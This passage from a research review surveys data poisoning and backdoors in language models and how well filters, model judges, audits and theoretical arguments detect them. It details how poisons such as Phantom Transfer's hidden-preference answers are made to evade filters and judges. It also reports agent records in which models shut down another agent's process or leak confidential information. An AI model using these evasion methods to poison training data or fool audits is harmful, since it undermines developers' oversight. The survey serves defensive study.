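| Embeddings clearly apart from clean ones | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE, SCAn | 12.5 points of success with a blended trigger, about 1 with a patch, plus extra altered images |
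| A word that doesn't belong | ONION | Little, if the trigger is a familiar name or phrase |
| The trigger, or a strong reaction to it | STRIP, IMBERT and similar filters | About 10 points on Llama-3.2-1B, and the attacker has to know the tokenizer |
| A label that doesn't fit the content | High-loss filter | 37 points with 100 poisons in Wan and colleagues' attack |

Rare words are convenient backdoor triggers because a model can easily link a word that hardly appears in clean data to a new behaviour, but a backdoor can work without them. The separation between the embeddings of poisoned and clean examples is more closely tied to how a backdoor works, since the model has to respond to the trigger somehow. However, a backdoor can still work when that response is much weaker than in the early attacks.

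Wrong labels were the hardest feature for attackers to give up, because a mislabelled example forces the model to rely on the trigger. When the label is correct, the model can also learn it from the example's ordinary content. Both the adaptive image attack and SteganoBackdoor kept their wrong labels, and neither had to pass a filter that checked the labels against the content.

Qi and colleagues' results are a reason to combine filters that measure different things. One older attack they tested used only correctly labelled images and succeeded 93.6% of the time with no filter. A label check would probably have missed those poisons, but SPECTRE removed all of them and cut success to 1.6%. The adaptive poisons were harder for SPECTRE to detect but easier for a label check to catch. To pass both filters, an attacker would have to hide the poisons' embeddings and keep their labels correct, and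 these experiments don't show how potent the attack would then be.

The combination is less promising for instruction data, where many requests have no single correct answer. A poem that mentions the attacker's chosen country still answers a request for a poem, and its loss may be normal. Preference data have labels, but honest annotators often disagree about them.

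## Model-judge filters and poisons spread thinly over a whole dataset

A model judge reads the request and the answer together, so it can detect a slanted answer or a wrong label even when the wording and the embedding are ordinary. An attacker has to write poisons that a competent reader would accept to get past such a judge.

### What the judge knows

Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as their basic judge. It first looked for suspicious themes in a sample of the data, then filtered the data one example at a time. Only the first step can use patterns across examples, so if it misses the theme of an attack, the second step will filter for the wrong thing.

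The oracle judge skipped the first step because the researchers described the attack to it. Their description listed open references to whatever the attack promoted, as well as indirect hints. For an attack promoting Catholicism, the hints included Latin phrases, stained glass and an emphasis on tradition. The researchers told the judge to flag anything that could create a positive association.

### What judges catch

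Both kinds of judge did very well on attacks from earlier research.

| Poisoned dataset | Judge | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a made-up trigger word | Basic | 100% | 6.0% |
| Facts about Hitler that lead a model to adopt his persona | Oracle | 100% | 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes | Oracle | 100% | 0% |
| Two attacks that hide information in a code | Oracle | 100% | 0% |

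A simple filter that looks for unusually frequent words also removed every poison in the set with the trigger word. The filter caught none of the poisons in the set about Israeli dishes, even with a clean version of the dataset for comparison, while the oracle judge caught them all.

The coded attacks come from *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), which argues that checking examples one by one has fundamental limits because ordinary variation among harmless answers can carry hidden information. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of these attacks with harmless quiz questions. Their judge, here the larger GPT-5, removed all 1,035 coded examples in each set and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. But the judge had the codebook, so the result is weak evidence of how a judge without it would do.

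### Subliminal learning

The attack that defeated these judges grew out of *subliminal learning*, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief et al., 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one language model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on those numbers alone. The student sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal. A judge checking the training data would find only three-digit numbers, with no mention of cats.

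Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to shared starting weights. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher's base model, a training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher in general, whatever the outputs are about. They found no transfer between unrelated models, which would greatly limit the danger.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between unrelated models, but it was much weaker than when teacher and student were the same model. They compared students with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and their median increase was 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, only 14% of students beat every control, by a median of 2.5 points.

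Tang and colleagues also tested what carries the preference by replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Students trained on these sequences still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia model family and 5% to 36% in OLMo. At least some of the signal can therefore be a slight excess of certain numbers, which nobody could see in a single example.

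### The Phantom Transfer experiment

Draganov and colleagues applied this idea to ordinary instruction data. They gave a teacher model a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom, and had it write very short answers to the requests in Alpaca. They then removed visible references to the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. For example, the teacher with the preference for Catholicism answered "Madrid" when asked for the capital of Spain.

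The four students trained on the results were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. Each student answered 50 questions such as "Name your favourite religion", and the attack success rate was the share of answers that named the target. The rate averaged 51% over 32 combinations of teacher, student and target, compared with 0.25% for students trained on short answers from an unbiased teacher.

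The attack worked across model families, which is rare for number sequences, but its strength varied. GPT-4.1 could not produce a working pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because it would not take on the role. Among three other student models, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time after training on the pro-Reagan data, while Gemma-4-12B did so only 6% of the time.

The judges removed hardly any of the poisons. Every example in these datasets was a poison, so the share a filter removed is its true positive rate. The oracle judge removed between 1.4% and 5.8%, depending on the target, and the basic judge between 0.1% and 1.2%. The basic judge had removed 7.8% of a clean dataset, a larger share than it removed from any poisoned one. The examples it removed from the pro-Catholicism data included a random password and the first digits of a credit card number.

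The oracle judge's choices made more sense. From the pro-UK data, it removed an answer that gave tea and rain as examples of liquids, and one that wrote the equation of a line as *y = mx + c*, as British schools do (American schools usually write *b* instead of *c*).

### Success after filtering

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named each target once Draganov and colleagues had filtered or rewritten the data. The first row is a control in which they removed a random tenth of the examples.

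| Treatment of the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth removed | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Basic judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Oracle judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Embedding filters (range of four) | 50% to 72% | 64% to 82% | 49% to 76% | 30% to 36% |
| Classifier trained on real poisons | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Every answer paraphrased | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

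Small differences in this table mean little, because the researchers did only one training run for most conditions. OLMo-2's success rate rose from 2% to 35% after a random tenth of the pro-Stalin data was removed, but the removal is very unlikely to have caused the rise. Average success rates over all four students and four targets are more reliable. They were 55.7% after random removal, 53.3% after the basic judge and 47.7% after the oracle judge. The oracle judge may have helped slightly, but the attack still worked.

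The four embedding filters (Isolation Forest, SPECTRE, spectral signatures and activation clustering) had almost no chance of working in this test, because the dataset had no clean majority from which the poisons could differ. Draganov and colleagues also used a general-purpose embedding model, although three of these filters normally rely on a network trained on the suspect data. The results show that these filters can't protect a wholly poisoned dataset, but not how well they would work if only a small share of the data were poisoned this way.

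Paraphrasing was the strongest of the defences tested on all four students, bringing the average down to 35.9%. GPT-5.1-mini reworded every answer while keeping its meaning. The effects were uneven. On GPT-4.1 Mini, mentions of Reagan fell from 78% to 24%, but mentions of the UK rose from 36% to 52%.

A paraphrase can remove a preference from an answer's wording but not from its choice of subject. One answer in the pro-UK data listed "bin liners" among things people forget to buy for a party, and the paraphrase changed this to "trash bags". But if a teacher model answers "tea" when asked to name a liquid, a faithful paraphrase still has to mention tea.

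### Why the judges found so little

The low detection rates are partly a result of how the data was selected. Draganov and colleagues had already screened it with GPT-5.1-mini, the model they later used as the judge. For the screening, they gave the model the target, had it rate every example three times, and removed an example if even one rating showed a trace of the preference. The later test therefore mostly measured whether the same model would flag examples it had already passed. These poisons are adaptive because the judge itself was used to select them.

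The result is still informative, because such strict screening could have made the data harmless. The data still transferred the preference, so the judge either did not notice what carried it or did not consider it suspicious.

The classifier in the table is better evidence of how faint the signal was, because it learned from real poisons instead of following a description. It sorted examples into five classes, one for clean examples and one for each of the four targets. Its accuracy was roughly 30% according to the paper's main text and 40% according to an appendix, compared with 20% for guessing. At either accuracy, a single example reveals little about its author's preference, at least to a classifier of this size (4 billion parameters).

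Still, filtering with this weak classifier cut the pro-Stalin attack's success to zero. The classifier recognized pro-Stalin examples better than any others. A shortage of examples does not explain the drop, because 9,346 remained, more than twice as many as in the pro-UK set, which still worked. This is a single run, but it suggests that a filter can stop such an attack if it recognizes enough of the signal.

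It is less clear where in the dataset the signal lies. When the researchers first described the attack online, commenters pointed out that the pro-Stalin answers repeatedly mentioned "forging ahead" and crushing dissent, so a few revealing examples might have caused the whole effect. The researchers replied in a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), that the oracle judge removed all such examples and the attack still worked. This rules out the flagged examples as the explanation, but not fainter hints in the rest.

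Later work supports the idea of fainter hints. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up studies by Conmy and by Casademunt and colleagues found that model judges and people can often identify the preference by reading the data. Those studies attribute the transfer between model families to these traces of meaning. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless but had not formally tested human readers. Both findings can be right, because it is harder to tell which answers are suspicious than to tell what a thousand answers have in common.

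When teacher and student share a base model, the teacher's text may pass on a bias through more than its meaning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used paraphrases from a biased model as training data and strictly checked that they kept the original meaning. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. A judge could therefore understand such data correctly and still fail to flag the bias. The evidence so far covers only pairs that share a base model.

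### Looking at the whole dataset at once

In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) tried to find the hidden topic without judging any single example. They computed an embedding of every answer, subtracted the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same request, and averaged the differences over the dataset. Averaging cancels most of the random variation between answers but preserves a consistent slant. They then looked up the 20 entries closest to this average in a large list of candidate topics.

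When defenders could use a clean version of the attacker's teacher for comparison, at least one of the 20 topics matched the hidden preference 97% of the time. In 7% of cases, topics matched a preference that the dataset did not have. When defenders did not know the teacher and had to use other models for comparison, the figures were 57% and 11%. The vocabulary depended on the teacher. In one test, the words closest to GPT-4.1's pro-UK data included "telly" and "bloke", while those closest to Gemma's included "antiques" and "pub".

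This is a far stronger signal than any judge found, but the method identifies only a topic. It doesn't show which examples to remove, or whether the data favour or oppose the topic. It often finds only the general category, and it confused Reagan with Stalin. Each dataset was also wholly poisoned with a single preference, which is the easiest case for detection by averaging. If only 1% of the examples had been poisons, the slant in the average would have been a hundred times smaller.

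Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search instead for the instruction that would best explain the data. Suppose a teacher with the hidden instruction $s^*$ wrote the answers. For any candidate instruction *s*, the average loss of the original model on those answers is

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\big].$$

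The first term is the unpredictability of the teacher's answers to a request *x* and does not depend on *s*. The second measures how much the answers expected under *s* differ from the teacher's. It is never negative, and it is zero when *s* is the true instruction. So with enough data, no instruction explains the answers better than the one that produced them. This argument applies only to unfiltered data, and the data in Phantom Transfer is filtered.

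The best instruction is hard to find because there are so many possible texts. SALVE first learns a set of embeddings that works as an instruction. It then prompts the model to put the embeddings into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. On number sequences from teacher models with a preference for a particular animal, SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. In a comparison method, GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the dataset and proposed instructions over many rounds, and each instruction was scored. This method never named the animal. If the signal is purely statistical, a newer model that only reads the data may therefore do no better than an older one.

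SALVE also identified the animal in datasets that had barely changed the student's preferences. A poison can thus leave a trace even when it has little potency, so a developer can't infer from a trace how much harm the data would do.

No single detection method covers every case. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, argues that the part of the model a hidden signal depends on determines which audits can detect it. Averaging sentence embeddings suits a preference that shows faintly in word choice, but would be poorly suited to lists of numbers.

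### What the attacker gave up

One experiment might seem to show that stealth did not weaken these attacks. Draganov and colleagues made a second kind of dataset by adjusting the teacher's internal activations instead of giving it an instruction, and left in the open references to the target. Some answers were blatant, as when a teacher steered toward Catholicism was asked why someone might visit a zoo and wrote about the beauty of God's creation. Yet students trained on such data named the target or something closely related less than 20% of the time in most settings, and 26% at most.

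Openly expressing a preference is therefore not the same as transferring it. But the comparison changes how the data is produced as well as how openly it expresses the preference, so it doesn't show that a preference can be hidden without losing potency. Testing that would require training students on the instructed teacher's answers before and after screening. The main tests start from screened data, so the potency lost in screening remains unknown.

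The attacker did need more poisons. Wan and colleagues planted a backdoor with 100 blatant poisons, while the main Phantom Transfer datasets consist entirely of poisons. The share of poisons matters more than their number. In one test, 2,000 poisons with 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000, and both mixtures were 40% poison. According to the follow-up post, an even mix of open-ended poisons and clean examples had no effect.

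One plausible reason, suggested by a commenter on the post, is that the attack shifts the model's opinions in general, so every clean example pulls the model back toward its usual behaviour. Clean data doesn't counteract an ordinary backdoor this way, because it never contains the trigger. A developer could therefore weaken Phantom Transfer by mixing in clean data, but only with enough data from a source they trust.

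The poisons' effect also depends on how open-ended the requests are. Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than half the time with 5,000 poisons that answered open-ended requests, such as telling a story, but less than 20% of the time with 5,000 that answered moderately open ones. An open request leaves the teacher more choices, each of which can lean slightly toward the target, while a request for the sum of 2 and 2 leaves none. Answers to narrow requests still helped when the researchers combined them with open-ended poisons, but perhaps only because they replaced clean examples.

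The attacker's choice of target was also more limited than the four main examples suggest. Draganov and colleagues tried the attack for 30 public figures, using 10,000 examples for each. On the largest student model, with 27 billion parameters, mentions rose by at least 10 percentage points for 11 of the figures. On each of two smaller students, mentions rose that much for only six. The attack worked well for Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela on all three students, but did not work for Pablo Picasso on any of them.

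Some of the poisoned models also got worse at other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma's clean short answers but only 23% to 36% after training on its poisoned ones, a drop a developer might well notice. The drop was much smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher, from 70% to between 56% and 63%. All the filter tests used Gemma's data, so the poison whose stealth was better tested is also the one that did more noticeable damage.

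The developer's choice of training method affects potency too. Feng and colleagues trained their own students on Phantom Transfer data and found that LoRA always transferred the preference more strongly than updating all the weights. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so it can't explain this gap, although it might explain the one in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Penalising large weight changes, a plausible defence, also made the transfer stronger. They think such limits favour simple solutions, and a general liking for the target may be simpler to learn than thousands of slightly unusual answers.

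### Preference pairs and records of agents

An attacker may not need to write any text to poison preference data. One published method, logit-linear selection, keeps the pairs in an existing dataset whose labels best fit a hidden instruction, and leaves the answers and labels unchanged. Hu, Koyejo and Potts used it to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, and student models trained on them became more sycophantic or more malicious, depending on the instruction. A judge that examines such pairs one at a time would be examining authentic data.

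SALVE did better because it looks for what the pairs have in common. For almost all of the five student models, at least one of three runs produced a description that usually let another model guess the hidden trait. Such guesses almost never succeeded on randomly chosen pairs.

A model judge can also be the source of the poison. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) describes biased judges that passed traits to a student model only through their choices between two answers. A developer who uses a model to label or select training data therefore has to trust that model as well as the data.

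Filtering by content can fail even when nobody intended an attack. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 synthetic records of software agents at work, some of which included harmful actions such as shutting down another agent's process. In a test scenario, the share of runs in which the model leaked confidential information rose from 4.6% to 24.9%. When Dixit had another model delete every harmful action from the records before training, the rate was still 24.6%. Training on records that were harmless from the start gave a rate of 15.5%. The test used a single scenario prompt, so the exact rates may not carry over to others, but the deletions clearly did not remove whatever in the records made the model leak more.

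### Auditing the trained models

If filters miss the poisons, a developer can still examine the trained model. Draganov and colleagues first used Petri, a tool in which one model questions the suspect model at length and another rates the conversation from 0 to 10 for how much attention the suspect model needs. With Petri's standard instructions, the four pro-Reagan student models scored between 6.2 and 7.8, while an unpoisoned Gemma-3 scored 6.4.

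Simple questions about each model's favourite thing and its loyalties worked better. GPT-5 judged the answers and reported a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned students, compared with 30% of evaluations of the unpoisoned model. But it rarely identified the problem. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the evaluations of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma-3, and none of those of the other two students.

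A backdoored version was harder to expose. Half of its 50,000 training examples were poisons, which taught the students to favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan. The researchers could not get the reverse to work nearly as well. Direct questions to the backdoored students raised suspicion in 80% of the evaluations of Gemma-3 but in no more than 20% for the others, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. GPT-5 never identified the backdoor from the answers, which is unsurprising because none of the questions mentioned Reagan.

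An auditor with access to both the training data and the finished model has more evidence to work with. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built agents that read the dataset and use what they find to decide how to test the model. The agents caught half of the attacks, including some written in cipher, at a 1% false positive rate, but the work predates Phantom Transfer.

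## Arguments that an effective poison must leave a detectable trace

Even if every filter tried so far has missed a set of poisons, another filter might catch them, so these failures can't prove that the poisons are undetectable. Several researchers have argued that an effective poison must leave some trace. How much they prove depends on what they count as effective: shifting an average, overturning a classifier's confident predictions, or planting a rule that the model applies to new inputs.

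### Shifting an average widens the spread

Suppose an attacker wants to shift the average of some data. The clean points have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the attacker's poisons make up a share *e* of all the points. If the poisons all sit at the same spot, at a distance *r* from the clean mean, the overall mean moves by *er*. The variance in that direction becomes

$$(1-e)+e(1-e)r^2=(1-e)(1+er^2).$$

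The first term on the left is what remains of the clean points' variance, and the second comes from the gap between the clean and poisoned points. The shift grows with *r*, but the extra variance grows with *r*², so moving the poisons outward increases their detectability faster than their potency.

With 3% poisons at *r* = 10, the mean moves by 0.3 and the variance rises from 1 to 3.88. A developer who accepted no variance above 1.1 would limit *r* to about 2.1 and the shift to about 0.06. Spreading the poisons out doesn't help the attacker, because it adds variance without moving the mean further.

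At *r* = 2.1, no single poison looks odd. If the data follow a bell curve, about one clean point in 28 lies at least that far out. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that the problem is worse with many dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, each coordinate adds about 1 to a point's squared length, so ordinary points have a length of about 100. A filter that checks only length has to accept poisons of that length too. An attacker can put all of that length into one direction and move the mean by 0.03 × 100 = 3.

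But the variance in that direction would then be about 292. Capping the variance at 1.1 in every direction still limits the shift to about 0.06, however many dimensions there are. If the attacker scattered the poisons in random directions instead, they might be impossible to tell from clean points, but their effects on the mean would largely cancel out. The developer therefore only has to find poisons that shift the mean in the same direction.

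The cap requires a lot of data, because even clean samples vary more in some directions than in others by chance. With 52,000 points, the size of Alpaca, normally distributed data in 10,000 dimensions would have a measured variance of about 2.1 in its most variable direction, even if the true variance were 1 in every direction. A cap loose enough to allow for this would let through a shift of about 0.19, three times as much.

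### Removing the points that pull together

Robust mean estimation turns this argument into a filter. The algorithm finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is no larger than clean data would produce, it stops and accepts the mean. Otherwise it removes points that lie far out along that direction and repeats the check. Spectral signatures, the embedding filter of Tran and colleagues, runs one round of this for each label.

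Some clean points also lie far out, so the algorithm can't remove only poisons. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) gives a version for cases where the developer knows little about the data except a limit on its variance. This version may remove many clean points, but with high probability the number it removes stays roughly in proportion to the number of poisons.

The argument proves that a large shift in the mean leaves a trace, but a small one can be undetectable. Even with unlimited data, no method can estimate the mean of poisoned, normally distributed points more accurately than to within about *e*. Two such distributions whose means differ by that much overlap almost completely, so an attacker can make them identical by adding different poisons to each. If the developer knows only that the clean variance is at most 1, the unavoidable error rises to about √*e*,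 or 0.17 for 3% poisons. Whether this matters depends on how much an attacker can achieve with a small shift.

### From averages to trained models

Most attackers want to change a model, not an average. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) connected the two through gradients. An example's gradient describes how changing the model's parameters would affect the loss on that example, and so how hard and in which direction the example pushes the model.

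When training finishes, the pushes from all the examples roughly cancel. Suppose the poisons have dragged the model away from where the clean data would have taken it, so that the clean examples still have an average gradient *g*. The poisons' average gradient must then be

$$-\frac{1-e}{e}\,g.$$

With 3% poisons, this is about 32 times as long as *g* and points the opposite way. The poisons need large gradients that point in similar directions, which raises the variance.

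The SEVER algorithm trains a model, computes every example's gradient and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It removes the examples furthest out in that direction, then retrains and repeats. If the variance of the clean gradients is at most σ² in every direction, SEVER has at least a 90% probability of finding a model whose average gradient on clean data is at most about σ√*e*. For convex losses, such as those of linear classifiers, the model's loss on clean data is then also close to the lowest possible.

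Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on the Enron spam data against 96 settings of the attack that Koh and colleagues had used to defeat five filters. When poisons equalled 1% of the clean data, the classifier's error after SEVER was at most 7.34%, while the worst errors after the other filters ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. The error without poisons was 3%.

With 3% poisons, SEVER's worst error was 13.53%. In six of the 48 attacks examined, SEVER could not detect some poisons until it had removed others. The first model assigned these poisons the attacker's labels, so they had no gradient and a score near zero. Once SEVER had removed the others, the new model's predictions no longer matched those labels, and the scores rose. A third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4% or less in all six attacks.

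This is good evidence, though the test of adaptive attacks was limited. Diakonikolas and colleagues picked the settings that hurt SEVER most, but did not design a new attack around its score.

### Why the argument weakens for language models

SEVER's guarantee requires that the clean gradients not have very large variance in any direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that real data often have a few such high-variance directions, and an attacker can hide poisons along them. The theory also needs more examples as the number of parameters grows, but fine-tuning often adjusts billions of parameters with a few thousand examples. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, SEVER guarantees only that small changes to the model would hardly improve its loss on clean data, which can be true even of a bad model.

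Backdoors pose a deeper problem because they work while barely moving the mean. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues backdoored, the poisons were 0.00016% of the training tokens. If *e* is that small, a variance cap of 1.1 allows poisons 250 standard deviations from the mean, and they move the mean by only 0.0004 standard deviations. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor, which has little to do with the poisons' share of the total.

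Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, show that even a linear classifier can learn a backdoor alongside the normal rule. If the trigger is a word that never occurs in clean emails, the classifier can give that word a large weight without changing its answer on any clean email. The number of poisons needed doesn't depend on the number of clean emails, so the poisons can be an arbitrarily small share of the training set. Once the classifier fits all the training data well, the poisons' gradients may be too small for SEVER to detect.

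These poisons do leave a trace, since no clean email contains the word. The trace doesn't show up in the average, but a filter that rescales the data by their clean variation, as SPECTRE does, would give that word enormous weight.

Manoj and Blum also describe a case in which the attack can be detected during training. Suppose a clean classifier could separate the two classes with a certain margin, and the trigger moves an example by no more than that margin. With enough poisons, no classifier with that margin can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples. A developer who knew what margin to expect would notice that the training loss never reached zero. This works only for small triggers, and few developers know the margin of data they haven't yet cleaned.

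Gradients can still expose poisons in language models. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a filter that computes each example's gradient in the model's output layer and measures how evenly its strength is spread over different directions. The spread was more even for poisons than for clean examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because a poison has to teach the trigger and preserve normal behaviour at once.

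In tests on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four attacks, the filter caught every poisoned example and reduced attack success to zero. Without the filter, attack success ranged from about 50% to 99.5%. On one dataset, the published scores imply that the filter also removed about 9% of the clean examples.

The four attacks were easy to detect because every poisoned answer ended by telling the reader to click on a malicious link. None of them was designed to lower this score. As with other per-example filters, an attacker with the same public model could compute every score in advance.

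### Effective triggers and separable datasets

An argument that covers backdoors has to start from the change in the model's predictions. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) claim that any attack that effectively poisons a dataset can be detected, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

The proof uses *conformal prediction*, which measures how plausible a label is for a new input. The developer chooses a score for how badly an example fits a model trained on a dataset. A label's plausibility is the share of examples that fit no better than the new input would with that label. The *prediction set* contains every label whose plausibility is above a cut-off *c*.

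Data are *exchangeable* if reordering them would not change their joint probability. In that case, a new clean example is equally likely to take any rank among the others, so its true label falls outside the prediction set with probability at most *c*. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, and it holds for any dataset whose examples come in random order from one source.

Suppose a developer has a clean dataset *D* and a poisoned version *P*. Write $p_D$ and $p_P$ for the plausibility of a label according to each. An attack is effective at a triggered input *x*, with true label *y* and attacker's label *t*, if

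$$p_D(x,t)<\min\big(c,\;p_D(x,y)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \max_{z\neq t}p_P(x,z)\le c<p_P(x,t).$$

The attacker's label is implausible given the clean data, and less plausible than the true label, but it becomes the only plausible label once the data are poisoned.

For example, the trigger might be a sticker on a stop sign, and the cut-off 0.05. The clean data might give "stop" a plausibility of 0.60 and "speed limit" 0.02, while the poisoned data give them 0.03 and 0.70. The two prediction sets then have no label in common. An effective attack always has this result, because the poisoned set contains only the attacker's label and the clean set excludes it.

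If both datasets were clean, their label sets would have no label in common for at most 10% of inputs. Each set would omit the true label at most 5% of the time, and at least one must omit it if the sets don't overlap, so the two rates add up to the 10% limit. Esfandiari and colleagues get 9.75% by assuming that the datasets are independent. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a poisoned dataset that began as a copy of the clean one, but the 10% limit doesn't depend on it.

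Their *Conformal Separability Test* makes this comparison one input at a time. It takes the lower of the two plausibilities for each label, then reports the highest of these values. In the example, the lower values are 0.03 for "stop" and 0.02 for "speed limit", so the result is 0.03. The test flags the image because this is below the cut-off.

### What the test found on images

Esfandiari and colleagues added a small patch to images from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. They trained one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then ran the test on 500 new images with the patch and 500 without. The table gives results for a cut-off of 0.05.

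| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Patched images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 52.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 93.6% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 98.6% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 72.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100% | 98.3% | 0% |

The researchers picked new images to patch on every pass through the data, so the poisoning rates understate how many different images they patched during training. At a rate of 0.01%, they patched five CIFAR-10 images per pass and up to 1,000 over the 200 passes.

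Detection rose with the attack's success, as the argument predicts. The test's design almost guaranteed this result, because the test flags images on which the two models confidently disagree, and a successful attack makes them disagree.

The test also did well against Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters correctly labelled training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen target. It missed 9% of the attacked images and flagged 3% of clean ones, though the attack worked only 35% of the time. The target is not one of the altered training images, so a developer who knew that something was wrong with the target would still have to find which images to remove.

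### How much the separability proof covers

The proof depends heavily on its definition of effectiveness, which requires the poisoned data to rule out every label except the attacker's. Suppose the poisoned data give "speed limit" a plausibility of 0.40 and "stop" 0.30. The model may well choose the wrong label, but both prediction sets still contain "stop", so the test flags nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an attacker who accepts a less confident mistake.

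The theorem's guarantee is also modest. Esfandiari and colleagues describe it as detection that does better than guessing. The true positive rates in the table were measured on two image datasets, not proved.

The developer also needs a clean dataset for comparison, but could simply train on that dataset instead. In these experiments, directly comparing the two datasets would have revealed every altered image. The method makes more sense for protecting a trusted source that somebody might tamper with later. But if the new data differ from the old for innocent reasons, such as new subjects or a new camera, the two are no longer exchangeable and the false alarm limit no longer applies. Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much clean data the test needs.

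*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) describes a later detector for models that learn from pairs of images and texts. It limits the chance of passing a poison as clean only if the poison is exchangeable with the examples in a reference set, and an adaptive attacker has a strong incentive to make poisons that violate this condition.

The proof also covers only classification, with a finite list of labels and a trigger that the attacker adds to existing examples. An instruction dataset has no finite list of labels, and an attack that makes a model somewhat more hostile to a politician has no single wrong answer to detect. Even when two datasets can be told apart in principle, an ordinary filter may miss the difference, as with the poisons of Furukawa and Oprea.

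### Planting a rule means teaching it

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker can plant a trigger that nobody else can work out. A trigger can be a rule that covers endless inputs, such as every sentence with a certain structure, so blocking the known examples is not enough. The worry is that the rule could work like a secret key, which the attacker can use easily but the defender can't recover from any number of examples.

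Kaneko proves that this can't happen if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Let *V(x)* be 1 if an input *x* is a trigger and 0 if it isn't. The attacker trains a model on a sample *S* of inputs labelled by this rule. The trained model fails to misbehave on a share ε₁ of new triggers, and misbehaves on a share ε₀ of other inputs. Now define $h_S(x)$ as 1 if this model misbehaves on *x* and 0 otherwise. Its error as a guess at the rule is

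$$\Pr[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]=\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1).$$

The training procedure's only information about the rule was the labelled sample, and it produced a model that predicts the rule's output on new inputs, so it is a learning algorithm for the rule. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same procedure and expect the same accuracy. If the attack works on 90% of triggers and misfires on 5% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the defender's model is wrong on 7.5% of inputs.

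A rule too hard for anyone to learn is therefore also too hard to plant this way. A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is in the input, a defender who can inspect the model and its inputs can read it. Otherwise, the model can only have learned the key from the labels.

### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker trained each model to give one fixed hostile reply to triggers. The defender trained a copy of the same base model on an equally large labelled sample to classify whether an input was a trigger.

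In the first experiment, inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An input met the easy rule if the number in one secret position was at least 512. It met the hard rule if the sum of the 16 numbers, each multiplied by its own secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The ranges below cover the four models after training with 10,000 triggers. Accuracy is averaged between triggers and other inputs, with each group counting equally, so guessing scores 50%.

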